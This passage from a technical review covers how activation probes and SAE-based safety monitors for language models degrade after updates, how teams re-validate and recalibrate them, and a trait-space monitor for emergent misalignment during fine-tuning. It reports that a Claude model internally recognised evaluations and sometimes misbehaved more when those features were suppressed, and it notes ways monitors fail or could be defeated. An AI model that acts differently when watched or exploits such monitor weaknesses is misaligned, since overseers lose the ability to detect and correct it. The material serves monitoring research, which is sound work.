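Tsatsos tested larger updates than Duan did and found much less damage to AUC. He trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text generated by its larger R1 model.

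The direction from safe to unsafe XSTest prompts rotated by 17 to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes were not trained on, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Directions based on properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

These changes are small partly because the new models separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the old ones, which made up for some of the loss from rotation. On the distilled Llama model, a new probe reached an AUC of 0.930. By the cosine formula, a 35° rotation should reduce this to 0.886, but the old probe reached 0.897. That is 0.011 below the 0.908 it reached on the base model and 0.033 below the new probe.

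The old probe still did better than expected from the angle, possibly in part because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's w, which differs from the line between the two class averages. A measured rotation of 35° therefore does not show that a monitor has failed. The estimates are rough because XSTest has only 450 prompts and the test groups shared most of their training data.

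Tsatsos's results also show signs of a threshold problem. With the threshold unchanged, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models.

Tsatsos and Duan disagree less than they appear to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's most stable monitor, but XSTest probes can perform worse after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim cite a test in which the average AUC of standard probes on that dataset fell by 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points after LoRA training on refusals.

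The choice of layer probably matters too. Duan's rates average over six fixed layers, including some that a developer might never use, while Tsatsos chose layers that worked well on the old model, as did Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim found drops in AUC of up to 0.106 at other layers. Duan also used only the last token, while the other two studies averaged over several, which could cancel some of the change at individual tokens. Shire and Kim do not explain why their results differ from Duan's.

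### Probes built on relative positions

The test that Shire and Kim cite comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which proposes a different kind of probe. Its inputs are the angles between an activation and the activations of several hundred reference examples, called anchors, rather than the activation's coordinates. After an update, the developer runs the anchors, which need no labels, through the new model and keeps the same probe weights.

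If an update rotates every activation together, the angles to the anchors stay the same, and so do the scores. In the paper's tests on two Qwen2.5 models, these probes held up better than standard ones under quantization, LoRA and QLoRA. A shift can still change the scores, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles between them. The threshold would therefore need checking even if the AUC were good.

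### Updates after which a new probe recovers less

Duan's finding that retrained probes recover almost everything may not hold for heavier training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe that identified which of several labels in the prompt belonged to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted on the new activations reached 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The task has no direct connection to safety, but the result shows that a moved direction doesn't always account for all of a probe's lost accuracy.

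Realignment has also had mixed results elsewhere. Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission, tested frozen probes on two models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment without labels often closed much of that gap, but it sometimes made the probe perform worse than it did when frozen. In Duan's tests, by contrast, all 111 repairs succeeded.

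A retrained probe can do worse than an old one. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to give less toxic answers, using a separate text classifier to choose the preferred ones. On the updated model, probes from before the training had an AUC of 0.866, while newly trained probes had only 0.770. The model may have stopped representing toxicity as clearly, but the new probes also had fewer toxic examples to learn from. The share of toxic answers had fallen from 23% to 11%, which would leave about 55 among 500 training answers. The experiment used one random seed, so the gap could also be partly due to chance.

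Developers who use a probe as a training target can no longer rely on it to check the resulting model, so they need to fit a new probe to that model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that this step mattered most.

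## How to re-validate a monitor after an update

After an update, a team needs to know whether each monitor still ranks inputs correctly and whether its threshold still gives an acceptable number of false alarms. The table gives a procedure for checking both. Experiments support some steps, while others are based on reasoning.

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Runs a full check after any training of the weights and a spot check after quantization | Evidence, from small models |
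| 2. Examples | Keeps labelled harmless and harmful examples that it never uses for fitting | Reasoning |
| 3. Measurement | Recomputes AUC, and recall and false alarms at the working threshold | Evidence that AUC alone misses failures |
| 4. Repair | Moves the threshold if only the scores have shifted, and realigns or retrains if the ranking is worse | Evidence for each repair, reasoning for the order |
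| 5. Second measurement | Tests the repaired monitor on examples that played no part in the repair | Reasoning |
| 6. Record | Saves the versions, settings, scores and decision | Reasoning |

### When to check, and on which examples

Duan recommends a full check after any training that changes the weights, because fine-tuning made far more of his probes stale than quantization did. When he varied the threshold for a large drop in AUC from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of LoRA update. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same probes, so a team that has checked one form can probably just spot-check the other. Duan's failure predictor can help a team decide which monitors to check first, but he warns against using it in place of a new measurement.

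Some changes that don't alter the weights also deserve a spot check as a precaution. A new chat template or system prompt changes the text before the token that the probe reads, and a different type of processor can change the activations slightly.

The examples should match the text the monitor runs on in use. In 12 comparisons, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. A team can label a set of prompts once and reuse it after every update. A monitor for deceptive answers takes more work to test, because the team has to generate new answers with the updated model and label them.

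Real traffic is the best source of harmless examples. Anthropic reports that evaluations and real usage appear largely distinguishable from Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, so a false-alarm rate measured on artificial prompts may not hold for real users.

Unusually difficult harmless prompts can also lead to a poorly chosen threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested detectors for requests about biological weapons. Their harmless examples included prompts from OR-Bench, and they expected many more false alarms on this set than on typical traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of such prompts would be too high for ordinary traffic and would miss harmful requests unnecessarily. It makes sense to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and keep the difficult prompts as a separate test.

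### How many examples a check needs

To measure a rate p to within e at 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

independent examples. For a false-alarm rate near 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 harmless examples. For a recall near 80% and a margin of 5 points, it is about 250 harmful ones. The first figure is rougher than it looks, because a 1% rate produces only about 15 false alarms in 1,520 examples. An exact calculation for 15 false alarms gives an interval from about 0.55% to 1.6%.

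Stricter thresholds require much larger samples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations that was calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Measuring that rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,350 examples.

A large test set can still contain too few examples of one kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists 33,132 short harmless prompts for testing, but its false-alarm rates on difficult multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of these. The probe the researchers selected flagged 7 of the 61, or 11.5%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%, so the team might not notice if an update doubled that rate.

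The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. The Gemini researchers made their 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of jailbreaks to fewer than 1,000 attacks. A probe that catches one version of an attack will probably catch many of the others, so these prompts provide less information than 17,108 independent examples would.

Running the old and new models on the same examples makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the monitor flags 15 of 1,520 harmless prompts on the old model and 30 on the new one, with 12 prompts flagged on both. The false-alarm rate has risen by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. With different prompts for each model, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

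The amount of labelling required depends on what the monitors have in common and whether the labels remain valid after an update. The table gives the total number of labels, with 1,520 harmless and 250 harmful examples for each monitor.

| Arrangement | 1 monitor, 1 update | 10 monitors, 1 update | 10 monitors, 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors read prompts and share the harmless examples | 1,770 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
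| Monitors read prompts and have separate examples | 1,770 | 17,700 | 17,700 |
| Monitors read answers, which need new labels after each update | 1,770 | 17,700 | 212,400 |

The team can share examples between monitors only if they are harmless by every monitor's definition, and each monitor still needs its own difficult cases. Even without new labels, the team has to run the model on every example again. In the first row, that is 4,020 runs per update, or 48,240 in total.

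More monitors also mean more false warnings about the monitors themselves. Ten monitors with two rates each give 20 measurements per update, or 240 over 12 updates. With 95% intervals, about 12 of the 240 will miss the true value by chance. To be 95% confident in all 20 measurements from one update together, a team needs about 2.4 times as many examples per monitor, or roughly 3,600 harmless and 590 harmful examples.

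Cunningham and colleagues considered recall at a single false-alarm rate too noisy for comparing classifiers, so they summarised recall over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced on a logarithmic scale. This focuses on the range that matters for a monitor. Like AUC, the measure doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so a team still has to count the alarms at the threshold it uses.

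### When to recalibrate, realign or retrain

Duan's order of repair is realignment, recalibration, a small new classifier fitted to a few labels, and then full retraining. Realignment met his standard in every case that needed repair, so his experiment didn't test the order of the later steps. Shire and Kim found that realignment can restore AUC but leave the threshold wrong.

Choosing the repair based on the measurements is more sensible. If AUC has held but the false-alarm rate has moved, the team only needs a new threshold. If AUC has fallen, realignment is reasonable when the monitor detects a property of the input. If the monitor detects a property of the model's behaviour, realignment may hide a real change, so retraining on newly labelled answers is safer. After realignment or retraining, the team has to set the threshold again.

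To recalibrate the monitor to a 1% false-alarm rate, the team scores 1,520 harmless examples on the new model and sets the threshold just below the 15th highest score. The true rate at that threshold is uncertain by about 0.5 percentage points, so the team needs a second set of 1,520 harmless examples to check it. The team then measures recall. If recall is too low at every tolerable false-alarm rate, moving the threshold can't fix the monitor.

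The Gemini researchers set their threshold differently, by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on difficult prompts 2. With these weights, the selected design missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Under an earlier scheme that gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the figures were 39% and 0.21%. A team that changed its error weights and its model at the same time could easily blame the model for such a difference.

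Retraining a probe may need less data than testing it. The Gemini probes were trained on 3,175 examples, while the test set had about ten times as many short harmless prompts. The researchers trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and used validation data to choose the best. Choosing among 100 probes on the test set instead would inflate the chosen probe's score.

While a monitor is under repair, a separate classifier that reads text can provide some protection. It doesn't depend on the model's activations, so an update can't make it stale in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers. This suggests the text classifier will catch some of what the probe misses, although the result concerns a working probe, not a stale one.

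The record should include the model version, layer, token position, chat template, number format and processor type, along with the probe's weights and threshold. It should also include each example's score, because a later reader can't tell from AUC and two rates how the scores shifted. Each new version should be compared with the first validated version as well as the previous one, since ten successive falls of 0.01 in AUC add up to 0.10.

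### Extra checks for monitors built on SAE latents

A monitor built on an SAE latent also depends on the latent's label, which an update can make wrong without affecting reconstruction. To check the label, a team can collect texts that activate the latent in the new model, both strongly and weakly, and mix them with texts that don't. A reviewer who doesn't know which texts activate the latent then decides whether the label fits each one. If the label fits 90 of 100 activating texts, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The team should also look at texts that activated the latent only in the old model, since the monitor may now be missing cases it used to catch.

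The second check tests whether the latent still affects behaviour. The team suppresses and amplifies it in both versions on the same prompts and compares the results. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a similar screen before scoring latents in their crosscoders, keeping only those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect, as rated by Claude. A latent that fails this test may still detect the right inputs, but the team can no longer claim that it drives the behaviour.

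The third check is whether the dictionary now leaves more of the activation unreconstructed. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), calculated with and without the dominant direction, measures this overall. A more useful test is to train one classifier for the monitored behaviour on the reconstruction and another on the residual, then compare their performance before and after the update. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on the reconstruction and rises from 0.60 to 0.85 on the residual, evidence of the behaviour has moved to a part of the activation that the latents don't capture.

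If the old dictionary fails these checks, the team can refit it or fit a crosscoder to both versions.

| Option | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old dictionary | Latents keep their numbers, so old and new scores are comparable | It has no latents for features it never learned |
| Refit the dictionary | It describes the new model better | Refit noise can move or remove a latent, and each replacement needs a new label and threshold |
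| Fit a crosscoder | It links each latent across the two versions | It can make old features look new, and its latents normally need activations from both models |

If the old dictionary passes the checks, keeping it is the best default for a running monitor. A standard crosscoder is a poor replacement because the operator would have to run the old model alongside the new one, but it is more useful for finding out what an update changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives in their design because missing a difference is worse in a safety audit. That tradeoff is reasonable when people review the results, but not when each false positive would interrupt a user.

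### What developers report

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic studied probes as a cheaper alternative to separate safety classifiers. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the system by about 25%. A probe that reused the main model's activations added almost nothing to that cost and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of that model's size.

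The Gemini work led to production probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its tests cover input changes in detail, including longer prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Neither the Anthropic study nor the Gemini paper discusses how to re-check a probe after a model update.

The red-team prompts in the Anthropic study came from attacks on Claude 3.5 models, but the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet models, and the attackers had no access to the probes. A team that reuses old attacks after an update faces the same limitation, since people may find different attacks once they can try the new model. The stored examples therefore show whether a monitor has got worse on known attacks, but not how well it will resist new ones.

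Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of evaluations became more prominent during training. When researchers suppressed the features involved, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Another Anthropic system card covers unsupervised model diffing and the monitoring of chosen features.

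Model diffing of this kind can find a change that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't measure an existing monitor's recall or false-alarm rate. A team needs labelled examples to measure those. The Sonnet 4.5 result also shows why good behaviour in tests is incomplete evidence that an update was safe.

### Reading fixed directions during fine-tuning

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for checkpoints instead of individual inputs. It tracks movement along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the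 average activations under the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1.

They took these directions from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at the last input token. If h₀ is the original average, h_k is the average at checkpoint k and d is a trait's direction, the movement is

(h_k − h₀)·d / ‖h₀‖

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used the seven movements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers to a standard set of 72 questions. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured rate exceeded 6%. This label is noisy, because going from 4 misaligned answers to 5 is enough to cross the threshold.

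Each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had its own monitor, calibrated on four fine-tuning datasets and tested on three others. Across 468 checkpoints, the AUC was 0.989. The monitors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. When seven random directions replaced the seven trait directions, the monitors missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints. But there is little evidence that all seven traits are needed, since monitors using honesty alone missed only 2.8%.

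A frozen SAE fitted to the original model did much worse, missing 32 to 42% of dangerous checkpoints. This is weak evidence against SAE monitors in general, because this SAE had only 256 latents, fewer than the activations had dimensions, and it was applied to the average activation over all the prompts instead of to each prompt's activations.

The monitor reads fixed directions, so fine-tuning can rotate a trait away from them. This matters less than for an ordinary probe, because the random forest only needs dangerous training to move the activations as it did during calibration. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate readings. Mapping the activations back to their old positions would defeat this monitor by removing the movement it measures.

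The stress tests show how much the monitor depends on its calibration. All the results below use the random forest.

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same set-up | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Matched dangerous and safe answers about extreme sports | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Reworded prompts for finding the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, after calibration on LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
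| Phi-4 14B, after calibration on other models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after calibration on other models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after calibration on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Already misaligned starting model | 100% | 0% |

The matched test is the best evidence that the monitor detects more than the amount of training. Safe and dangerous fine-tuning used the same prompts with different answers. In Llama, safe fine-tuning moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous fine-tuning, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high.

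Under full fine-tuning, the AUC was still 0.931. Much of the problem was the alarm threshold, since lowering it from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%. But the researchers found the 3.5% threshold using the test labels, which a team wouldn't have in advance.

Longer training required a different monitor, which combined movement along one main axis with the number of steps. In runs of 626 steps, it caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged at most 2.8% of the safe ones for any model. It flagged a checkpoint when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 0.5, and it worked well only near that cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 made it miss 26% of the dangerous Llama checkpoints, and lowering it to 0.4 made it flag 25% of the safe Qwen ones.

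The monitor also gives little advance notice. In 4 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other 4. It is therefore most useful as a lightweight way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues have not tested it on reinforcement learning or on models with deliberately hidden backdoors.

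The monitor fails on misaligned starting models because it measures change from the starting point, and a model that is already misaligned can stay misaligned without changing much. Recalibration didn't solve this. With a 10% threshold, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint as well as every dangerous one. A team that fine-tunes a model several times should therefore test the starting version's behaviour directly before each run.
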